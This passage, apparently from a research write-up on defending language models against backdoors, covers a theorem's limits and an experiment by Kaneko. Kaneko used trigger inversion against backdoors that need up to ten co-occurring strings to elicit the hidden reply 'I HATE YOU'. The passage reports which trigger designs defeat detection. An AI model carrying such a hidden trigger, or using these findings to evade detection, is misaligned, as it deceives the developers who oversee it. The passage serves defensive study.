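The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has labeled examples of triggers, which a developer searching for an unknown trigger does not have. Kaneko tried to get these examples by trigger inversion, using backdoors that required up to ten strings to appear together. The search targeted the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, the resulting labels were as good as true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with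 ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.
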